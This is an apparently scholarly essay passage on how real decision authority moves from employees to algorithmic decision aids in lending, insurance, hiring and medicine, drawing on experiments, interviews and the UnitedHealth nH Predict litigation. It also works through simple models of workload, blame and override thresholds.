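Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how this happens between a superior and a subordinate. The superior has formal authority, so she may choose any project, but finding out which projects are good takes effort. If she has made that effort, she picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, she usually does better to approve the proposal of a subordinate who has studied the matter than to pick blindly, provided they want roughly the same things. The subordinate then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

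A loan officer with an AI decision aid is in the superior's position. She learns enough to form her own view on a share E of applications, and she controls the outcome of those even when she agrees with the aid. For the remaining 1 − E, she accepts the recommendation because she has no view of her own to compare it with. If E falls from 0.9 to 0.1, she goes from controlling nine applications in ten to controlling one in ten, even if her job description stays the same.

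The comparison has a limit, because software, unlike a subordinate, has no aims of its own. "The decision has moved to the system" is shorthand for saying that when an employee accepts a recommendation without examining it, the people who chose the data, the target and the threshold control the outcome. Some of them may work for the supplier.

Aghion and Tirole include overload, urgency and performance measurement among the factors that determine a subordinate's real authority. All three matter in offices that use decision aids. An organisation can also move decisions more directly, by changing who has the right to make them.

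### Traffic lights in lending

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (HIIG, 2025), which summarises interview research by a German institute for internet and society, describes how banks sort loan applications with a traffic-light system. Credit agencies such as Schufa supply a score, and the bank's own model uses it to calculate the risk of default. Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow means the case is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision.

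The front-desk employee who meets the customer can see the score but decides nothing when the light is green or red. She advises applicants, helps them avoid mistakes in the data and forwards cases to the analysts. She can therefore still affect what goes into the model, and sometimes whether anyone takes a second look. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave. He would never have expected to be able to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker he spoke to found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The exception depended on the adviser asking and the caseworker being willing to depart from the standard procedure.

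Most of the systems HIIG describes follow fixed if-then rules, and learned models are not yet common in this part of banking. So front-desk employees can lose authority over decisions to a system that does not use AI. Some of the employees did not know which kind of system they were using.

The analysts seem to have kept both the right to decide and control over the decision, but only in the yellow cases, and the bank determines how many of those there are. Suppose that out of 100 applications, 60 are green, 25 are red and 15 are yellow. If the bank widens the green and red ranges until only 5 are yellow, the analysts lose two thirds of their decisions, although they can still decide every case that reaches them. They also cannot learn from their own work whether the system is right to reject the red applications, because they never see them.

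An arrangement of this kind is at least open inside the bank, where staff can acknowledge that the front desk didn't refuse the loan. The consultants at the German bank with the CleverLoan system also knew that they had lost the power to decide. It is harder to tell who controls a decision when an employee may reject a recommendation but has to do something extra first. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, give the example of software that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are the default, and employees must justify any departure from them. The software is equally good in both offices, but it has more influence in the second. Yasseri and colleagues also point out that employees may have to follow a system they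 distrust, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they trust it.

### Attention

An employee who is free to reject a recommendation may still not check it closely enough to find a reason to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. A loan officer who approves a bad loan because the screen shows "Approve" may be showing automation bias. Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough, usually because one assumes that it is working. If the software fails to flag a forged payslip and the loan officer misses it because the software normally catches forgeries, she has been complacent.

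A 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, described by Adensamer and colleagues, shows how a decision moves from the employee to the system. Participants used an aid that diagnosed faults and advised on how to deal with them. After working well for a period, the aid made faulty recommendations, which participants had to identify. All participants were complacent to some extent, which the researchers traced to how participants gathered information to check the aid. Where complacency was high, participants also acted on the wrong advice.

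Experiments with newer systems have found large effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or the recommendations showed no racial preference. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. However, they took part online, their own jobs were not at stake, and they would not have to work with the people they chose.

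Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's suggested diagnoses, which they could ignore. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions shown to half of the doctors. That half scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the other half. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Part of the gap may exist because the comparison group had good advice that the first group lacked. An experiment would need a group that gets no advice to test whether wrong advice is worse than none.

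Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) ran a small experiment, reported in *Fired by an algorithm?*, and analysed the answers of 76 final-year students of human resource management. Each student chose a penalty for each of five fictitious employees, from 0 (no consequence) to 4 (dismissal). Forty-five students also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 real disciplinary cases, and the other 31 did not. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made them strict.

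One employee had come in twenty minutes late for the second time in three months. Six human resources professionals had agreed on verbal counselling, a 1 on the scale, but the fake algorithm recommended suspension with an improvement plan, a 3. Students without the recommendation averaged 0.98 and students with it averaged 1.55. The advice made them harsher, but most did not adopt it, and the median answer was 1 in both groups. The effect was larger in another case, where a commission had confirmed an employee's racist conduct. In that case, the professionals chose suspension, the algorithm recommended dismissal, and the average rose from 3.02 to 3.74.

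Bartosiak and Modlinski conclude that people conform to biased algorithms, but their scenarios do not all support this equally. In a case of theft, the algorithm recommended dismissal, which the professionals had also chosen. In a case of alleged sexual harassment that was still under investigation, students without advice averaged 0.33 and those with advice 3.03, almost the same as the professionals' 3. If the professionals are the standard, the strict advice improved the students' decisions in these two cases and made them worse in the other three. The experiment is good evidence that advice influences people's decisions, but whether it makes those decisions worse depends on how good their judgement was to begin with.

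There is also evidence that employees notice errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answered calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decided which reports to investigate. A model gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault caused some scores to be miscalculated without the workers' knowledge. The workers were not ignoring the tool, since their decisions changed when it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a miscalculated score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas participants in many laboratory experiments have little more than the case on the screen and the recommendation.

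Some people rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice, often after seeing it fail a few times, even though the advice may still be better than one's own judgement. Algorithm appreciation, the opposite preference, appears mostly in tasks that look like calculation. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers overruled the hiring test too often for their firms' good, whatever their reasons. Adensamer and colleagues cite research by Christin on criminal courts and web newsrooms, where managers praised the new systems and employees avoided them as far as they could.

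Accuracy does not seem to decide between these reactions. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites an experiment in which seeing other people use an algorithm increased its adoption more than information about its accuracy did. HIIG found that many employees in German lending lacked the technical understanding to judge their systems, and warns that this can lead them to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. The risk of automation bias therefore varies with the employee, the information she has and the office she works in, so an organisation can't assume that its staff will or won't catch the errors.

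### Time

Checking takes time, which employers often hope to save by introducing the aid. Suppose a loan officer has 240 applications and a working day of 480 minutes. A real check, in which she reads the file and forms her own view, takes ten minutes. Signing off a recommendation takes one. If she checks n applications and signs off the rest, then

10n + (240 − n) ≤ 480,

so 9n ≤ 240 and n ≤ 26.7. She can check at most 26 applications, or 11%. This assumes that she never takes a break or answers the telephone.

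If the aid is wrong in 10% of the 240 decisions she signs that day, it makes 24 errors. A random selection of 26 applications would include two or three of them, and she would sign the other 21 or so.

Changing these figures has a large effect on how many applications she can check. If each sign-off takes two minutes instead of one, signing off fills her whole day and she can check nothing. If the bank halves her workload to 120 applications, she can check 40 of them, or 33%, which is three times the original rate. If she gave every application a real check instead of just signing off, she would get through 48 a day. A bank that assigns her 240 has in effect decided that she will not examine most of them, even if its written policy requires her to.

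She could do better by choosing which 26 to check, for example the large loans or those close to the threshold. The Swedish screening trial used this idea, reserving second readings for the mammograms with the highest scores. But if the aid also selects the cases for checking, she will not see errors that look like ordinary cases.

American health insurance offers an extreme example, though part of it is only alleged. According to a review by the news organisation ProPublica, cited in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated process. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from the industry-critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that a complaint against Cigna alleges batch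 denials at about one a second. At that speed 300,000 denials would take 83 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, or the full working time of about 150 doctors for two months. A doctor who spends a second on a claim has not examined it, although this does not prove that the denial was wrong, since a simple rule can correctly reject a duplicate bill.

### Unequal blame

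Even an employee with plenty of time may have reason to follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong. If she overrides the aid and the customer defaults, her name is on the exception. If she follows it and the customer defaults, she did what the system advised and what her colleagues would have done.

Let q be her probability that the system is wrong in a particular case, b_o the blame she expects for a wrong override, b_f the blame for wrongly following, and c the effort of overriding, such as writing a justification. If she follows the recommendation, her expected cost is q·b_f. If she overrides it, she will be wrong with probability 1 − q and makes the effort in any case, so her expected cost is (1 − q)b_o + c. Overriding pays only if

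(1 − q)b_o + c < q·b_f.

Adding q·b_o to both sides gives b_o + c < q(b_o + b_f), and therefore

q > (b_o + c) / (b_o + b_f).

With equal blame and no effort, the threshold is 50%, and she overrides the aid whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right. With b_o = 10, b_f = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 11/12, or 92%, so an officer who is 80% sure that the aid is wrong will still follow it. If the effort is more than the blame for wrongly following, the threshold exceeds 100% and she never overrides. With b_o = 2, b_f = 10 and c still 1, the threshold falls to 25%, and she rejects some recommendations that she thinks are probably right.

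These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the premise that people blame a wrong override more heavily, which has some support from research on mock jurors. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told American adults about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, and 50% did when the AI had missed it too. If a radiologist cares only about her chance of losing such a case, and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 73 / (73 + 50), or 59%, which is above 50% but well below 92%.

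What other professionals would have done matters too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, accepting the advice protected the doctor from liability better than rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care did not protect her in the same way. Following the aid therefore protects a doctor best when it agrees with ordinary practice, which is also when she has least reason to override it.

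Kornowicz and colleagues asked participants in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm and choosing between a senior analyst and an AI tool for help with a report. They learned what people at the firm usually did, which option they themselves had chosen, and that the client was unhappy with the result. Participants regretted the choice more if it went against the usual practice, and it made no significant difference whether they had observed that practice in a superior or in colleagues. If everyone follows the aid, an employee may expect to regret an override that goes wrong, even if no manager would punish her.

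Another finding from the same experiment goes against the premise. Participants regretted choosing the AI tool more than choosing the analyst, although less so where AI was the norm. They also blamed the technology less than they blamed a human adviser, and this increased their regret. A person who relies on software may therefore feel the failure is her own, which would make b_f larger. The study measured imagined regret after choosing an adviser, so it is only indirect evidence about overriding a recommendation. Neither this study nor the juror experiments observed managers judging their own staff, and the ratio of b_o to b_f could be quite different in that setting.

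In lending, one reason for unequal blame does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The bank never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid, so when the officer follows a wrong "Reject", nobody discovers the mistake and b_f is close to zero. If she approves the loan against the aid's advice and the customer defaults, the bank's records show the mistake. Even a perfectly fair manager who judges only by known results would therefore teach her to follow every "Reject". This reason does not apply to a wrong "Approve", because the bank sees a default whether or not the aid recommended the loan.

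### Loss of skill

An employee who seldom makes a decision on her own may get worse at it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks possible growths during the examination. The centres still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for the 648 patients they examined without the software.

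That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced, so they seem to have lost a skill they already had. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a difference in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect grows, or whether doctors recover once they work without the software again.

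Decision aids can change people's habits as well as their skills. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people steered robotic vehicles by remote control. Automatic steering assistance made drivers less inclined to give way to someone who had given way to them, and this continued after the researchers switched the assistance off. The experiment shows that an aid's effects can outlast its use, although giving way to another driver is very different from assessing a loan.

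There is less evidence from offices. Bartosiak and Modlinski cite theoretical work suggesting that organisations which rely on algorithms may overlook remote and extreme outcomes, because people learn to anticipate these through experience. Traffic-light lending would be a good place to test this. Front-desk employees who don't decide clear cases get no practice at it, and a new analyst who sees only yellow cases never learns what an ordinary good application looks like. Employees who joined after the lender introduced the system may never have developed the skill.

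Loss of skill can also become an argument for removing the employee's right to override the aid. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases, and an employee corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations. Her accuracy with the aid is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 92.3%, which is better than the aid alone. If, after some years, she corrects only a fifth of the errors, her accuracy falls to 89.3%, and the organisation would get better results without her. A manager who looks at these figures would see that her overrides lower accuracy, but might not ask whether using the aid had weakened her skill.

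### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth depends on whether nH Predict, a tool from the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth, only informed decisions or made them. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The dispute concerns elderly members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth stopped paying while they were in nursing facilities after leaving hospital.

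Journalists, not a court, reported what the company told its staff. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises a November 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that the company had pressed medical staff to cut off payments strictly in line with the algorithm. STAT also said it had seen internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, these show that managers gave clinical employees a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates this target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

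If these reports are correct, the target matters more than the wording on the screen. One per cent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. An employee who had to meet the target for each patient would have almost no discretion, even if a physician signed every denial. If managers measured the average over many patients, she could extend one stay only by shortening others. Discipline for departing from the projection raises b_o in the formula for unequal blame, and an employee who follows the projection faces nothing comparable.

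The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool is a guide to help the insurer inform providers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage follows the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company has also said only medical directors decide on coverage. Both this and the reported target could be true, because medical directors could have formal authority over denials while a staff target tied to the tool's projection gave the tool much of the real authority.

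The plaintiffs, who are patients and their families, allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, they base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On these figures, about 2 of every 1,000 denials are appealed, and nobody has tested the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far below 90%. It could also be high, and a company that looked only at complaints would not find out.

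In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise, which the ruling did not decide.

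In the dispute over evidence that followed, the company asked to begin with a single question, whether it had used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors in the named patients' cases, and the court refused. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board and records of the performance evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations on such care. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. Records of what happened to employees who departed from the projections could reveal more about who really made the decisions than the program itself could.

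The company objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in the case. In its order, the court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which it described as confirming that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong.

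In August 2026 the company asked to add a new defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from recovering part of a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for a physician review they did not get. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company could have raised this defence as early as 2023 and that the request came too late. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the company has since filed a new answer to the complaint.

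The case is still a proposed class action. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and sets about 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. No court has yet decided whether the physicians or the tool determined when the payments stopped.

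## How employees answer for decisions they did not make

UnitedHealth denies that its tool makes coverage decisions, whereas everyone at the German bank that uses CleverLoan accepts that the system decides on small private loans. A loan consultant still has to tell the customer the result in person and say something about the reasons. Researchers have studied employees in this position mainly through interviews and observation at a few workplaces. Such studies can show what employees do and how they explain it, but not how common it is.

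### The consultant's job before and after CleverLoan

Strich and colleagues held their interviews in 2019, about two years after the bank introduced the fully automatic version of CleverLoan. They illustrate the change with Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years.

Under the old procedure, Tim described his plans and finances in Sarah's office, and she decided partly on figures such as his income and partly on her impression of him. Two weeks later, she reviewed his documents and noticed that he sometimes overdrew his account and still owed money to another bank. She approved the loan anyway because of their relationship, and set the terms. Tim signed the following week and had the money five days later.

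Sarah types Tim's details into CleverLoan and clicks a button, and within minutes the screen shows a rejection. The system also generates a guideline for the conversation: Tim's debts are too high, so Sarah should advise him to pay off his existing loans and apply again. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, which Sarah could once have accepted, but now she has to refuse. If the system had approved the loan, he would have received the money the same day.

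The old procedure may not have been better. The bank had blamed its high default rates on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements, and Sarah's approval looks like an example. The bank was also losing customers to online lenders that took days instead of weeks, and it had too many service employees and too few qualified consultants. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profits rose after the change, though they give no figures.

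Sarah could not alter or reject the decision because the bank had chosen software without that function. She also could not enter anything else she knew about Tim, because the software had no field for it, or challenge the supplier's secret criteria, which the system kept revising. For example, after many refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, the system detected a higher default rate among recent arrivals and began refusing everyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve that criterion and could have rejected it, but its members did not work at the bank and never met the customers.

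### Experienced consultants and newcomers

Before CleverLoan, loan consultants needed special training and were highly regarded in the bank and the town. One compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Afterwards, most of the experienced consultants felt that the system had reduced them to data entry assistants. The bank also moved service desk employees into the job after a short training course. They had the same job description, and for them the system meant a promotion.

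The experienced consultants protected their role in several ways. Some used the system's alerts to approach customers early. When one customer applied for a loan at another bank, CleverLoan alerted a consultant, who persuaded him to combine all his debts in a new loan from her bank. Others steered the conversation towards savings plans or provision for illness, where their advice still mattered. They also stressed that their new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline or a customer asked a difficult question.

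A few consultants went further and falsified the data. One said that changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two could turn a red decision green, because the system did not necessarily check the entry. The consultant believed that the system refused anyone with less than a year there, although Strich and colleagues put the limit at six months. Consultants were working out the rules by trial and error, so they may have got some wrong.

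The supplier introduced software to detect when consultants altered loan figures. Its former chief executive said that the supplier usually ignored a single consultant doing this but responded if it found several in the same branch, and that the bank was liable for any misconduct. A consultant who enters a false figure regains some real authority over the loan, but nobody can openly defend the decision.

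The newcomers were glad to leave the decision to the system, and one said of the job that "you can't actually make mistakes". If a customer objected to a refusal, the newcomers could end the discussion by showing the rejection on the screen. They followed the guideline's explanations and illustrations and, when unsure, asked the supplier through a live chat, so their colleagues never found out what they didn't know.

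That is true only in that the mistakes would be the system's. Strich and colleagues point out that employees who have never assessed a loan lack the knowledge to question its decisions, so errors may go unnoticed. The guideline also had limits, as one newcomer admitted having trouble explaining some refusals convincingly.

Customers at this bank could therefore learn different things depending on which employee they saw. A newcomer might turn the screen round to show that the software had made the decision. An experienced consultant might change an entry to get the loan approved, or move the conversation on to a savings plan.

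These findings come from one large banking group, with more than 9,000 branches, at one point in time. German labour law may also have influenced them, because it often prevents employers from dismissing employees or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. The experienced consultants could stay after their job changed, so they had a reason to redefine it. In a country with weaker protection, some of them might have left before anyone interviewed them.

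### Four ways to present a system's decision

In *Let Me Explain*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) compare loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. At each workplace, a system had taken over a decision these experts used to make, but they still had to present the result to a client. The researchers observed each workplace for between about 31 and 180 days and interviewed both experts and clients.

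The bank appears to be the one that uses CleverLoan. It has the same number of employees (about 135,000), it adopted its system in 2017, and Mayer is an author of both studies. The newer study therefore should not count as independent confirmation of the first, but it adds fieldwork up to January 2025 and conversations with 15 customers.

**Masking** means hiding the system's output and explaining the decision in the expert's own terms. When CleverLoan refused a loan, it produced a page of bullet points approximating the reasons. Consultants often found these baffling. For example, the page gave an "unstable financial situation" as a reason for refusing someone with a good income and no debts. Consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and offered their own reasons. One found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency market had led to a new income threshold, reasoning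 that the customer would not know otherwise.

In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. A customer in this position doesn't learn that software made the decision. If the reason is invented, he may also waste time looking for an error in his credit record and miss a real one in the data the bank used.

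The newcomers in the 2019 interviews, by contrast, said they showed customers the rejection. Mayer and colleagues do not separate newcomers from experienced consultants, so it is unclear whether the newcomers later began to hide the output or whether mainly their senior colleagues hid it.

**Showcasing** means presenting the system's output to the client without adding one's own judgement. The recruiters' firm had introduced software that used personality traits to select applicants for interviews. The recruiters could no longer see résumés, but they still had to present the chosen candidates to senior managers, who had often dismissed their earlier choices. The recruiters therefore welcomed the scores as objective evidence. One recommended a candidate by saying she had "a super good AI score".

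Those managers knew that software had made the selection but learned little about why. The recruiters could not tell them much more. One recruiter did not know whether the traits in a candidate's word cloud were her strongest or weakest.

**Enhancing** means adding new expertise to the output. The seed sorters used to judge seeds by looking at them and rubbing them in their hands. The new machines used X-ray and other images and sorted the seeds immediately, so the sorters could not overrule them. At first the sorters masked the output by telling the supply chain managers that a batch had failed because of its colour or size, even if the model had rejected it for something else. The managers complained that this did not help them decide which country to send the seeds to.

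The sorters then studied the machines' images and graphs until they could link certain features to seeds that might sprout late or unevenly. They showed the images to the managers and explained what the patterns could mean in a particular climate. The managers could now see that a machine had sorted the seeds, and they also got advice that the machine had not supplied.

**Calibrating** means adjusting the output until clients can use it. The senior managers at the consumer goods firm were enthusiastic at first, but then began to ask whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months with the software's developers designing an automatic report that compared candidates with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions about their weak traits.

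The recruiters chose the comparison groups and wrote the descriptions of the scores, but the report looked like the work of the software alone. Senior managers could therefore mistake the recruiters' judgements for the system's, the reverse of what happened at the bank, where customers had mistaken the system's decision for the consultant's. A candidate might look weak because of the comparison group the recruiters had chosen, and a manager who saw only the chart would not know whom to ask about it.

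### When the expert's standing grows or erodes

Mayer and colleagues use "expert authority" to mean the right to issue decisions that clients can be expected to accept. This is closer to standing than to formal or real authority over the decision, because a consultant can have her customers' trust without any influence on their loans. They attribute the differences between the three workplaces to two conditions.

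| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do clients see the expertise as unique? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do experts meet the same clients often? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First practice | Masking | Masking | Showcasing |
| Later practice | Masking | Enhancing | Calibrating |
| Reported effect on standing | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger in the short run |

Experts whose clients valued their knowledge saw the system as a threat and hid its output, while the recruiters, whose clients doubted them, saw it as support. Whether experts later changed their approach depended on how much they learned from clients. Seed sorters and recruiters met the same clients repeatedly and heard from them what was wrong with their explanations. Loan consultants learned less, because a customer might apply only once in several years and tended either to assume that the consultant knew best or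 to try another bank.

The argument is plausible, but three workplaces are too few to test it. No case has both doubtful clients and infrequent contact. The workplaces also differ in other ways that could explain the result. The sorters' and recruiters' clients were colleagues, who could not simply go to a competitor. The sorters sometimes heard from buyers that seed they would have rejected was good, whereas the loan consultants got no such news about refused customers. This feedback might have taught the sorters as much as their meetings with clients did. A study of consultants who see the same business customers every month would help separate these explanations.

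The evidence on standing is also uneven. For the bank, it consists of customers' remarks and a manager's worry that people would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advice. Mayer and colleagues do not report how many customers left. They suggest that recruiters who hide their contribution may eventually lose standing too, but their fieldwork ended before they could observe this.

Clients can also accept an explanation that is wrong. The seed sorters ran small projects to see how image features related to growth in the field. These projects are a good way to check what the features mean for the seed, but they do not show that the model rejected a batch because of them. The supply chain managers also used the sorters' explanations to turn down buyers' complaints, so they had a reason to welcome a confident answer. An employee can therefore convince clients without being able to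 answer for the decision.

### When the system assists, decides or directs

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five worked with systems that scheduled staff, allocated resources or recommended management decisions. The researchers found that the help workers needed depended on whether the system assisted with a decision, made it, or directed their work.

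The doctors made the final decision, so they needed help checking the system. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it was less reliable because a scan was of poor quality or differed from the data it had learned from. He also complained that it showed everyone the same information. Experienced doctors wanted a brief signal to compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed the full reasoning so that they could learn from it.

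In banking, the system approved or refused loans, and workers needed an explanation to give customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers wanted a way to enter circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

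The bank workers particularly wanted to tell customers what would lead to a different result. An explanation of this kind is called a counterfactual. In a simple model it is easy to calculate. The applicant with the leaking roof had a 12% risk of default, which corresponds to a sum of z = −1.99 in the logistic regression. To reach the bank's threshold of 10%, the sum has to fall to

ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20,

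a reduction of 0.21. If the model adds 0.05 to the sum for every 1,000 of existing debt, the customer needs to pay off about 0.21 / 0.05 = 4.2 thousand, or roughly 4,200. The officer could then say, "Pay off a little over 4,200 and apply again", which is more useful than "Your debts are too high".

The advice holds only if the model stays the same. Tim could spend two years paying off his loans and then fail under CleverLoan's revised criteria. A bank may also hesitate to give its staff such figures, because a consultant would then know exactly which entry to falsify. A counterfactual can also be correct about the model without making the decision fair. A customer who learns that she needs another three months in the country knows how to get the loan, but she might still object to the rule.

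Where the system directed the work, employees had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said that his team usually adopted the system's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. People could in principle overrule his software, but Lee and colleagues class it as directing the work because of what the organisation expected.

These workers wanted to question patterns over time as well as single decisions. A crew member at a large chain wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether it was ranking people by speed. Nobody could tell from one shift. If the system chose at random among three people, the chance of it choosing the same person ten times in a row would be 3 × (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. To notice and challenge such a pattern, employees need records of many shifts and the criteria behind the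 assignments. They also need someone to raise it with, but the same crew member said he now had much less contact with managers and other workers.

Not everyone wanted more freedom to depart from the system. A supply chain analyst complained about people who ignored its output, because when one person did so, it disrupted the work of everyone who depended on that output.

Lee and colleagues describe a mismatch in which workers remain accountable for outcomes that the system has partly or fully decided. They acknowledge limits to their findings. Nearly every role the system plays corresponds to a single field of work, so bank staff may want explanations for customers because of the system's role, or because refusing loans is delicate anywhere. The researchers interviewed no customers or patients, so they can report what workers told these people but not what these people understood about who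 had decided.

With so few participants, the researchers could also easily have missed some needs. If three in ten bank workers had a certain need, a random sample of five would include none of them about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). This sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited volunteers through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. They report that the last interviews in each field revealed no new kinds of need, which suggests that they found the common ones but may have missed rarer ones.

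The interviews are better evidence of the problem and how it arises than of how common it is. The German and American bank workers used different systems under different laws, but both groups had to explain refusals they did not understand, so the difficulty is probably not limited to CleverLoan. Finding out how many customers receive an invented explanation would require comparing many conversations with the systems' records.

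### Worry after working hours

Employees may also continue to feel responsible for a system's output after work. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *When AI works, employees worry*, surveyed people who used AI tools at least once a week and worked partly or mostly from home. The first questionnaire asked how available the tools were and how much respondents depended on them for their tasks. Seven weeks later, a second asked about worry, rest and recovery. Of the 742 people who answered the first, 642 completed both.

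The central measure is what Zhang and colleagues call AI process vigilance, a continuing concern outside working hours about work that one has handed to an AI system. Its 12 questions cover checking on progress, concern about quality, expecting errors and a sense of having lost control. The researchers proposed a chain of effects and estimated each link in standard deviations, with controls for age, workload and other factors:

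| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| More available AI → more dependence on it | 0.486 |
| More dependence → more vigilance | 0.426 |
| More vigilance → more brooding about work | 0.411 |
| More brooding → less ability to switch off | −0.392 |
| More ability to switch off → better recovery | 0.402 |

An employee whose vigilance was one standard deviation higher thus scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher on brooding, a moderately strong association. The effect along the whole chain is the product of the five numbers:

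0.486 × 0.426 × 0.411 × (−0.392) × 0.402 = −0.013.

The effect is distinguishable from zero but very small (95% confidence interval −0.019 to −0.009). By this estimate, people with much more available AI recover only slightly worse by this route. Vigilance itself is more closely related to recovery, with a correlation of −0.35, so more vigilant people tend to recover worse. A preference for keeping work and private life apart did not significantly weaken the link between vigilance and brooding.

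The causal order in this chain is the researchers' hypothesis. They did not assign anyone to use more or less AI, and they measured vigilance, brooding, switching off and recovery in the same questionnaire. Someone who is already exhausted may worry more about everything, including the AI's work. Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse order, which fitted the data less well (0.862 against 0.989 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). This slightly favours their order, but comparing fit cannot establish which came first. Their measurement model fitted almost perfectly, with an index of 1.000 for 39 questions. Such a close fit is unusual for survey data and makes replication by another team especially desirable.

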